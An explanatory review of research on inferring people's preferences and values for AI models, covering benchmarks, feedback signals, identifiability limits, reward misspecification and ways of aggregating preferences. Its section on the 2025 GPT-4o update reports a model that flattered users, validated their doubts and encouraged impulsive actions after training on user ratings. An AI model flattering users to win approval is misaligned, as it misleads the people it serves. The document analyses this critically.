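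To test the method, Yoon and colleagues built 4,695 requests with missing details. The right value for a detail appeared several times in the user's history, once, or never. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with F1, which penalises both wrong and missing details. These are the averages over five language models when the request gave no other clues:

| What the model received | Value appears several times | Once | Never |
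|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Notes from A-MEM, another memory system | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE's description | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the verifier. In a comparison on three of the models, the score on these requests was 29.7 with the whole history and 57.9 with PREFINE. The generator alone scored 21.5, and letting the refiner rewrite each proposal five times without checking lowered the score to 13.4.

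Conflicting evidence made the task harder for every method. The researchers measured it with an *interference score*,

I = (4C + 0.25U) / (R + 4C + 0.25U),

where R is the number of past observations that support the preference, C the number that conflict with it and U the number that have nothing to do with it. For someone with six cheap choices and eight unrelated ones, I is 2/8 = 0.25. Two luxury hotel bookings would raise it to 10/16, or about 0.63. When a history contained conflicting choices and the needed value had never appeared, PREFINE scored only 17.4, compared with 12.3 for the whole history.

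The researchers built the users in this test from existing collections of synthetic and crowdsourced dialogues. One collection didn't record who was speaking, so they grouped sessions with similar preferences and treated each group as one user. They also set the correct answers by rule, so that a user who mostly chose cheap options should fly economy. Nineteen annotators agreed with 89.7% of the labels that marked options as cheap or expensive, but this doesn't show that people who eat cheaply also fly cheaply, since some people save on meals to afford a better seat.

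Like any record of choices, the description also leaves out why the user spends so little. If she is a student with no money, the description may stop being true once she has a well-paid job.

Yoon and colleagues point out that inferring preferences people never stated is a form of profiling, and that a company could use the inferred preferences to steer people's choices. They recommend letting users read and correct the description of their preferences. This is practical with PREFINE because its description is short, adding an average of 26 tokens (word fragments) to a request.

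### Inferring Schwartz's values from a month of chat

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a language model could use casual conversation to infer all 19 of Schwartz's values, which are broader than a preference such as liking cheap hotels. They named their method the *Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit* because they mainly wanted to know how people react to an AI system describing their values.

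Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. Day was instructed to talk like a good friend, and its instructions never mentioned values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about work, family, games, food and whatever else came up. They also filled in Schwartz's 57-statement questionnaire. A language model then used each person's chats to answer the same questionnaire on their behalf, giving a reason for every answer. Participants examined the results in a two-hour interview.

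The model gave exactly the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time, compared with about 17% for random answers. It came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time, compared with about 44% for random answers. The correlation between predicted and self-reported scores was about 0.58, which the researchers call moderate.

Predicting a rating to within a point is less impressive for values that most people rate highly. For self-direction in thought, the model came within a point 74.6% of the time, but it scored 0.01 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This can happen when nearly everyone gives a high rating and the model predicts a high rating for everyone, so its predictions are close but don't distinguish one person from another. The model's best scores on this measure were 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement.

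The model generally overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Yun and colleagues think it probably inherited this tendency from its training data. The conversations may also have contributed, since only 6.3% of the topics the researchers' software extracted were about culture. If the errors run in the same direction for most users, developers could measure them on a sample of people and correct for them. This would make the estimates more accurate on average but would not help the model tell users apart.

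Some errors came from treating silence as evidence. One participant rated the importance of a secure and stable country a 5, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never talked about it. Other errors came from reading too much into a detail. The model inferred that another participant cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab.

### Why conviction is not accuracy

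At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values. This statement is about AI in general, and someone could agree with it after seeing a few striking insights, even if many of the 19 scores were wrong. Participants had also compared two charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the model, without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the questionnaire's chart, so at least eight of the 13 who agreed must have preferred it too.

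Explanations can also change what people say about themselves. The participant who had rated national security a 5 read the model's explanation that he didn't really think about national security and replied, "Wait, this one is really true." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. If researchers counted his reply as confirmation, they would be measuring the explanation's persuasiveness along with the model's accuracy.

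People also give some credit to answers that merely sound pleasant. In another part of the interview, participants rated how much each of four unlabelled answers to the same question sounded like them, from 0% to 100%. Answers based on their chats averaged 77%, those based on their questionnaire scores averaged 73%, and even those based on randomly chosen values averaged 51%. An answer could also score higher for copying a participant's writing style, because the ratings didn't separate style from content.

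The questionnaire and the chats can both misrepresent a person's values, in different ways, so the model was not always wrong when its answers differed from a participant's. Two people realised that they had misread some of the statements. Another had given caring for nature a 5 but thought the model's 2 was fair, because she did little to protect nature despite caring about it.

Although 70% of participants did not feel uneasy about seeing AI analyse their conversations, 85% worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values. Yun and colleagues add that users reveal other people's values as well as their own. One participant talked about her mother's politics and another about his roommate's habits, but neither the mother nor the roommate had agreed to take part. The thesis supervisor's inbox would raise the same problem, because it contains her students' reasons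 for needing more time. Yun and colleagues argue that people should be able to see what a system has inferred, including about others, and to limit or revoke it.

### What people express in a single chat

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic extracted values from far more conversations, but deliberately learned much less about each person. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in February 2025, and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply required judgement more than facts.

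A language model read each conversation and labelled the values in it with short names such as "intellectual curiosity". It could infer Claude's values from explicit statements and from what the replies implied. If a user complained that her job didn't match her skills and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". To protect users' privacy, the researchers had the model label users' values only from explicit statements. In their example, someone choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion says he wants everyone to come and the family to grow closer. The model should record "family bonds", but it should not guess from his mention of the cost that he values including relatives with less money.

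The researchers found 3,307 different AI values and 2,483 different human values. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time. The most common values were mostly about doing a task well. Claude most often expressed helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Users most often expressed authenticity (3.8%), efficiency (2.6%) and clarity (2.2%).

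These values are not profiles of the users. Someone who asks Claude to make a cover letter clear and professional is describing the letter she wants, and might not care about either quality elsewhere in her life. The model found no stated human value in 54.9% of the conversations. The researchers also counted conversations rather than people, and removed anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations. This protects individuals but discards the unusual values that would best distinguish one user from another.

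Claude also influenced what people talked about. When a user expressed a value such as authenticity, Claude often expressed it too. An assistant that built a profile from such chats would need to separate what the user brought up from what she only accepted when the assistant suggested it.

### Daily logs from real people

A system needs many observations of the same person to build a profile. In *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected such observations from 42 people, who logged their meals, work, shopping, entertainment, moods and sleep for 28 to 44 days. The participants also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The paper's test, JARVIS-Bench, measures how many of those answers a language model can predict.

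The researchers tested 54 models with five levels of memory. At the lowest level, a model received no information about the person. At the next three, it received the first 14 days of the log, the full log, and the full log with a written profile. The highest level added a vague summary of the person's survey answers.

With no information about the user, the models averaged 34.8%. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%, so some answers are predictable for people in general. The full log raised the average to 47.2%, and the written profile added another 3.5 points. The best score with the log alone was 55.0%. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score overall, 73.2%, but it had the summary of the survey answers, which an assistant learning from everyday use would not have.

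About half of the events in each log are synthetic. The researchers used language models to fill the gaps between real entries, and planted clues to the survey answers in the new events. A model could therefore do well partly by finding clues that another model had written. When the researchers removed the synthetic events for four models, accuracy with the full log fell by 2 to 11 points. Much of the evidence therefore came from the real entries, but the published scores are somewhat higher than real logs alone would support.

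The final group of participants is also not entirely typical. Of the 70 people who enrolled, 20 were excluded because they logged too little or didn't finish the survey, and another eight because they failed a check in which participants judged a sample of the synthetic events written for them. If they failed because those events didn't resemble their lives, the test leaves out some of the people who are hardest to imitate.

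A second task shows that knowing someone's habits is not enough to know when to act. For 254 real events, participants recorded whether they would have wanted help, and in 111 cases they said yes. Ten models predicted these answers from a written account of the events, with F1 scores ranging from 53.8 to 70.5. A system that offered help every time would have scored 60.8, and four of the ten models did no better. None of the ten was among the newest models, but any assistant that interrupts its user is worth comparing with one that always offers help.

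### When a life event changes a preference

Even a good profile goes out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes to explore philosophical questions through Socratic discussion. After she becomes a chief executive, she wants short, direct frameworks, but never says so. An assistant that remembers her old preference perfectly will now give her the wrong kind of answer.

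Real conversations rarely show when or why a preference changed, so the researchers generated synthetic ones. Their software creates a user, changes some of the user's preferences after certain life events, and writes six months of chat to match. The user mentions each event without stating the new preference. The test contains 4,245 questions about 360 such users. Each question has five possible replies, and if the preference has changed, one of them usually fits the old preference.

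Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models in the main test, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. Models could do worse than chance because the researchers kept only questions that five models, several of which were also in the main test, had got wrong without seeing the history. The obvious answer was therefore usually wrong, and the scores cannot be compared directly with those from JARVIS-Bench.

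When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. They were also 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both differences are consistent but small. The models also did badly when nothing had changed, so failing to notice a change explains only part of the low scores.

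The matched test gives clearer evidence. For 200 questions, the researchers kept only the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. They then added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus the stated change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

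Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the amount of text wasn't causing the failures. The models did much better when the user stated the change. Even then, GPT-6 Astra was wrong about half the time, which means it also had trouble applying a preference it had just read about.

Searching the history for relevant passages lowered scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on changed preferences with the full history and 42.2% with passages selected by a standard keyword search. A search for philosophy is unlikely to find a conversation about a promotion, even if the promotion changed how the user likes to discuss philosophy. GPT-6 Astra's score also fell, from 27.0% to 21.5%, when it took notes on the relevant conversations and answered from those notes. PREFINE's summaries worked well, but Yoon and colleagues had assumed that each user's preferences stayed the same. When preferences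 change, a model taking notes may leave out the event that explains the change.

A language model generated the simulated changes to be plausible, but they may not match how real people change. A real chief executive, for example, might enjoy Socratic discussion more than ever. At least two of three human annotators picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions. This shows that people can guess what the software's developers intended, but it doesn't show what any particular person would want.

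In a 13-week study, 160 people listed six preferences that each experience they had planned might affect, and rated those preferences before and after it. After 17.5% of the experiences, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. Most experiences produced no such shift, so an assistant that rewrote its profile of a user after every new job would often overreact, but a life event is a good reason to ask the user whether her preferences have changed.

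### Why ratings and clicks mislead

Logs may also contain ratings and clicks, which are easy to collect and already numerical but hard to interpret. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one reply, usually within seconds, and doesn't show whether the user liked the facts, the tone or being told she was right. A click depends on which options the system offered and where it placed them. If a user always picks the first of three draft emails because it is at the top, her clicks reflect the layout more than her values.

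An assistant can also mistake its own choices for evidence of the user's preferences. If it infers that a user prefers economy class, it books economy, and she may accept this because changing the booking is a nuisance. If it then counts the booking as her choice, it will become more confident without having learned anything. It should record which details the user chose and which it filled in for her.

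Many people never rate replies, so *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) scores each reply from the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" count as −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" count for up to +1. A sudden change of topic reduces the score's weight, because the message may have nothing to do with the previous reply. The system uses the scores to learn which remembered preferences are worth bringing up again.

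In tests with simulated users, this mainly reduced users' effort and had little effect on how often they completed their tasks. Real people are harder to interpret; for example, they may write "thanks" when they have given up. The model that extracts preferences from the conversation finds 97.5% of the preferences it should, but only 37.7% of what it extracts is correct, so the system relies on later steps to filter out the errors. This approach may be acceptable for choosing how to format an answer, but it would be a poor basis for a list of someone's values that other programs might read.

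### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

Training a model on such signals can make it *sycophantic*, meaning that it tries too hard to please. This happened with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew four days later, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

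OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check (quoted in Willison, 2025). User feedback, by contrast, tended to favour agreeable replies.

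An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the supervisor asks ChatGPT whether her refusal to a student was fair. ChatGPT could candidly reply that it was too harsh, or flatter her by praising her consistency. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users would rate them 0.6 and 0.9 on average. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.62. At 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed.

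OpenAI was training one model for everyone rather than inferring a particular user's values. But it ran into the same problem, because people can enjoy a reply that conflicts with something they care about. The supervisor might give the flattering reply a thumbs-up and still want to treat her students fairly.

OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But trials with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released the model. It judged these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just added to the training, so a model that had learned to earn good ratings was likely to pass.

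In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with replies that people come to regret, but only if those people find out what went wrong. For example, the supervisor might never learn that her refusal was unfair unless the student complained.

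## What interaction data cannot settle

More interaction data would correct some of an assistant's mistakes about its user, but others would remain no matter how much data it had. A person's priorities are *identifiable* from a kind of data if only one account of those priorities would fit an unlimited amount of it.

The supervisor's past refusals fit a rule-breaking penalty of 5 and one of 20 equally well. This ambiguity exists only because the assistant has seen too few cases. Her answer to a request with a severity of 8 would rule out one of the two penalties.

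Other ambiguities remain however many choices the assistant sees. The delivery robot's speed-first user, for example, has a β of 2 and prefers the fast delivery by 0.6. The logistic choice model uses only the product of these numbers, 1.2. If her weights on speed and quiet were twice as large and β were 1, the difference would be 1.2 and the product would still be 1.2. The same happens for any two options, because

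(β/2) × (2R(A) − 2R(B)) = β × (R(A) − R(B)).

The robot therefore can't tell whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly, or cares less and chooses carefully. This does no harm while the robot only picks deliveries for her, because doubling the weights doesn't change how she ranks the options. But it matters if the robot has to weigh her wish for speed against her neighbour's wish for sleep.

Comparisons also don't show how good the options are. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that data from comparing two replies to the same prompt identify only the difference between their rewards. If the supervisor prefers one draft to another, she may like both or think that neither is fit to send. An assistant deciding whether to send anything needs a different kind of answer from her, such as "neither".

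Even the difference is identifiable only under certain conditions. One is that every combination of relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data. If all the drafts about work are formal and all the others are informal, nobody can separate the effect of tone from that of topic. A few informal drafts about work would help, but more drafts of the same kind would not.

### Separating goals from mistakes

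Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that even varied data cannot remove. They imagine an observer who already knows a person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to split π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's habits, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

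For any reward function whatsoever, some planner fits. Suppose the supervisor refuses every routine request for an extension. At least three accounts explain this:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|
| To apply her rules consistently | She picks the best option | Refusing |
| To grant every extension | She always picks the option she likes least | Granting |
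| Nothing in particular | She refuses out of habit | Either |

The second account predicts exactly the same emails as the first, although it sounds absurd. The logistic model also allows it if β can be negative, because reversing the signs of both β and the reward difference leaves their product, and so the predicted choice, unchanged.

Scientists usually choose among such surplus explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help. A program for the simplest pair that fits needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce the person's policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into the account in which she wants nothing and just follows that policy. This habit account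 is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair. The reversed account adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, so those two are about equally simple.

A realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify which biases a person has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account has to include both this effect and its size for each good, such as chocolate or wine.

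Part of this argument is informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little code. They conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, citing the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. But the problem posed by the reversed account doesn't depend on that conjecture. As long as the reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one, a preference for simplicity gives an assistant no good basis for choosing between granting requests and refusing them.

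### Whether modest assumptions are enough

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few minimal assumptions about people's goals and planning, enough data would settle the rest. People guess each other's goals all the time, after all, and their guesses often agree. If behaviour and simplicity can't explain this agreement, people must share further beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a sensible choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*.

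One modest assumption is that people take the best available action more often than any other. This rules out the supervisor who always does what she likes least. It also rules out the supervisor who wants nothing, because all her options would be equally good and she should choose them equally often.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that this assumption lets an algorithm tolerate some errors in its model of a person's mistakes. If the algorithm uses the logistic model but her mistakes follow some other pattern, it will still infer a reward function that gives the correct optimal policies, as long as she takes every action occasionally and the best ones most often. The algorithm needs unlimited data, and it has to know what each action leads to and how much less she cares about later rewards, but it doesn't need to know how she distributes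 her mistakes among the inferior actions. For many everyday choices, then, the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann seems right.

An algorithm that infers a person's preferences from their most frequent choices fails when those choices are mistakes. Suppose a supervisor is so tired during exam season that she refuses seven out of ten requests that she would grant on reflection. The algorithm will conclude that she prefers to refuse them, and each further exam season will make it more confident. Its developers could include tiredness in their model of how she chooses, but they would need to know how strongly tiredness affects her and which of her refusals were mistakes.

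The user could tell the developers which refusals she regrets. To use her answer, they would have to assume that she judges better in July than in May, which is plausible here but not always. In experiments that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about the rational way to choose between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Modest assumptions seem to be enough where people agree on what counts as a mistake. Where they disagree, the developers' own view of rationality partly determines what the system concludes about its user.

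### Which ambiguities matter

An ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which kinds of data are good enough for which uses in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They assume a finite number of states and actions, unlimited data, and a person who behaves exactly as the choice model says, so their results describe the most that anyone could learn from each kind of data.

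| Kind of data | Finds the best policy in the same environment? | Still works if actions have different consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching someone who always takes the best actions | Yes, for situations she reaches | No guarantee |
| Watching someone who follows the logistic model | Yes | No guarantee |
| Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, with logistic mistakes | Yes | Yes, if the new consequences were already possible |
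| The same comparisons without mistakes | Not always | No guarantee |

A user's comparisons can reveal more about her preferences if she sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she ranks three deliveries as bad, acceptable and excellent. Their rewards could be 0, 4 and 10, or 0, 9 and 10. If she never makes a mistake, her comparisons reveal the order but may not reveal the sizes of the gaps. The robot then can't tell whether she would give up an acceptable delivery for an equal chance of a bad or an excellent one, which is worth 5 on average. If she follows the logistic model, she will confuse acceptable with excellent more often when their rewards are 9 and 10, so the robot can infer the gap from how often she makes mistakes. This only works if her mistakes follow the model exactly, so developers shouldn't rely on it with real people.

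The last column of the table concerns an assistant that learns in one place and works in another. People choose actions by their average result, so watching a supervisor's choices reveals little about how she values each possible outcome. Suppose 80% of students accept her refusals and 20% appeal. Her reward might be 1 for an acceptance and −4 for an appeal, or −1 and 4. Both average 0, so both predict the same behaviour. If she moves to a department where half the students appeal, the averages become −1.5 and 1.5. If the first reward function is the true one, an assistant that had learned the second would start refusing students in order to provoke appeals.

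Skalse and colleagues proved that whenever the probabilities of the outcomes change, the learned reward function can favour any action in the affected situations. Their proof assumes that the reward can depend on the outcome as well as the action, which seems right for the supervisor. The assistant could avoid the problem by asking her to compare a refusal that a student accepted with one that led to an appeal.

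### When the choice model is wrong

Real people don't follow any of the standard choice models exactly, and some errors in the model matter much more than others. Skalse and Abate proved that if the logistic model is used with the wrong β, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly, given unlimited data. By contrast, a model that assumes people always act optimally is not robust to any errors.

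A wrong *discount rate* is more serious. This rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that a reward is multiplied by for each step the person waits for it. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, although they had supposed in their 2022 paper that it would lead to one.

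Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the discount rate assumed in the model of the person's behaviour differs from the person's own by any amount, nobody can guarantee a difference below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as very large, because the two functions are then almost unrelated. The result holds when there are finitely many states and actions, the algorithm observes the person's policy exactly, and actions affect what happens next. It also requires that *potential shaping* at the assumed discount rate doesn't change the behaviour the model predicts, which is true of all the standard models. Potential shaping changes a reward function by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step from state s to state s′, where γ is the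 discount rate and Φ assigns a number to every state.

An example shows how a tiny error in the discount rate can have such a large effect. Suppose a robot's reward function includes an extra 900 points for entering a depot and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.90, the penalty counts as 900 when the robot enters, so the two cancel out and never affect a decision, and an algorithm that assumes this rate can't rule them out. At 0.91, the penalty counts as 910, and the robot loses 10 points on each visit. If the user's real preferences involve differences of less than one point, the robot will put avoiding the depot ahead of anything she cares about. With a larger bonus and penalty, an even smaller error would have the same effect.

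In familiar surroundings, a robot that planned with the same wrong rate would still choose what she chooses, because the extra points would cancel out again. The inferred reward function can therefore be good enough for imitating her and still describe what she wants poorly.

The theorem concerns the worst case and allows any reward function. If developers allow only weighted sums of speed and quiet, the depot charges can't arise. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions may help, provided the true reward function is still allowed. This is a good argument for a short list of named values, but a list that leaves out something the user cares about excludes the true reward function.

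### Good predictions from the wrong features

Developers often judge a reward model by how well it predicts preferences it hasn't seen. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tests how informative this accuracy is, using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. Each task had a known true reward function, which the researchers used to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They trained a neural network on these labels and tested it on pairs from other trajectories. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and, for comparison, another to maximise the true reward.

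| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward depended on how far the spoon was in front of the mouth, with positions behind the head counted as negative. It should have depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Both measures give the same ranking when the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in most of the training examples. But the learned measure keeps improving as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

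Under the learned reward, this behaviour averaged 277 points and proper feeding only 124, so the training of the robots wasn't to blame. Under the true reward, the averages were −27 and 129.

Tien and colleagues then looked for conditions that make the problem worse. Removing irrelevant information, such as the speed of the robot's joints, helped a lot in the reaching task, but removing relevant information made performance much worse. When the reward model's input included the food on the spoon, the trained robot fed the patient 97.3% of the time. Without that information, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Noisy labels also made the robots' behaviour much worse, sometimes without lowering the accuracy of the reward model's predictions.

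Better data could correct these failures, unlike the reversed goals that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A few comparisons with the spoon behind the patient's head would have exposed the error, but more comparisons like those already collected, or a high score on them, would not have revealed that anything was missing.

Researchers keep finding the same problem and have proposed several remedies. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the robot may learn to prefer red boxes rather than large ones. The paper's method asks for a reason with each preference, such as "because it picks up the large box". It represents the behaviour and the reason as vectors, and splits the behaviour vector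 into a part that points in the same direction as the reason vector and a remainder. It then trains the reward model to predict the preference mainly from the first part.

The researchers tested this in simulations where they swapped the colours after training. Across their experiments, the method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions changed, and robots trained with it did up to twice as well on new tasks. The method depends on people giving their real and complete reasons. In its strict version, anything those reasons leave out cannot contribute to the preference. If the supervisor explains a refusal by citing the deadline but doesn't mention the student's two earlier extensions, the model learns to ignore the extensions.

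Reward models for chatbots can rely on the length or style of a reply in the same way. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to filter out such features and keep those that should determine the reward. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) takes a similar approach, and its experiments on synthetic and text data also produced more robust models.

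*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes the training data instead. A language model first identifies the qualities that should matter in a reply. The researchers then add pairs of replies that differ in one of these qualities. They also add pairs that differ only in other ways, and label these as ties. This improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%.

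All three methods need some way to decide which features are irrelevant. Length is irrelevant if people want correct answers, but a user who is always in a hurry may want short ones. A method that removes the influence of length for everyone would remove her preference too.

### What pooled data hide

Developers often train one reward model on many people's comparisons without recording who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises high school students about college. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which slightly pleases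 the majority but badly harms the students who need it.

Suppose 80% of students have high incomes and lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points on average, but students prefer the answer that leaves it out in 80% of comparisons. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, the average would be −0.4 and the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, even unlimited pooled comparisons cannot identify which option is best on average.

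They also proved what a standard reward model learns from such data. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, it ranks the options by their *Borda count*, which is the average probability that an option wins against the others. This can differ from what the majority wants. Suppose three people rank three replies A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A:

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
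|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, although most people prefer A to B. If the developers had never included C, A would have won. The developers' choice of which replies to show people therefore affects which one the model ranks first. Ranking replies by their average also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three supporters of A said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

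Pooling is usually harmless when the hidden differences affect every option in the same random way, because the learned ranking then usually matches the average. In the grant example, the hidden differences don't affect every option in the same way, because income matters far more for that topic than for most others.

Differences are even less likely to be random when people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. A reward model may learn that technical answers are best for specialised questions, when they are actually best for experts. A patient who asks the same question would then get an answer full of jargon. Assigning prompts at random would remove the link between a person's expertise and the questions they judge, although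 experts and patients would still disagree about which answers are best.

Hidden context also affects an assistant with a single user. The supervisor may want short replies when she is travelling and longer ones at her desk. If the assistant doesn't record where she is, it will combine these preferences as it would those of two different people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects people's judgements. They tested the model on a dataset in which some people had compared replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the model, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores (r²) for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when they combined the two without saying which was which.

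They then used the range to make the model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. A model that scored each reply by the low end of its range did so 13.4% of the time, and was only two points less accurate on helpfulness. With this method, developers can detect that people disagree even if no one recorded why, but they can't learn what the disagreement is about. Caution also won't always help the minority. In the grant example, a wide range would count against the reply that poorer students need.

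### Choosing a rule for combining people

Even if developers knew everyone's priorities exactly, they would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose three people share an assistant, and they weight privacy at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The developers could choose the shared weight x that minimises

|0.9 − x|ᵖ + |0.9 − x|ᵖ + |0.1 − x|ᵖ,

where a larger p gives more importance to whoever is furthest from the result. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, published in 2026, describes earlier work that treats p as an ethical choice, ranging from utilitarian at p = 1 to egalitarian at p = ∞.

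| Rule | Shared weight | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total distance (p = 1) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Smallest total of squared distances (p = 2) | 0.63 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Smallest largest distance (p = ∞) | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

All three results come from the same data, and more data about these people would not favour one rule over another. A weight of 0.9 gives the majority exactly what it wants and ignores the third person, while 0.5 leaves everyone equally far from what they want. The egalitarian rule is also easier to manipulate. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can change its result significantly. If one of the two people at 0.9 claimed a weight of 1, the egalitarian result would rise from 0.50 to 0.55, while the utilitarian result would stay at 0.90.

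Developers face a similar choice when they combine people's rewards for different options. Suppose one option gives two people 9 and 1 points, and another gives them 4 and 5. Adding the points favours the first option, 10 to 9. Multiplying them, a rule known as the *Nash product*, favours the second, 20 to 9. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) found that the two rules sometimes disagree on real datasets, and that people seem to find the Nash product more intuitive.

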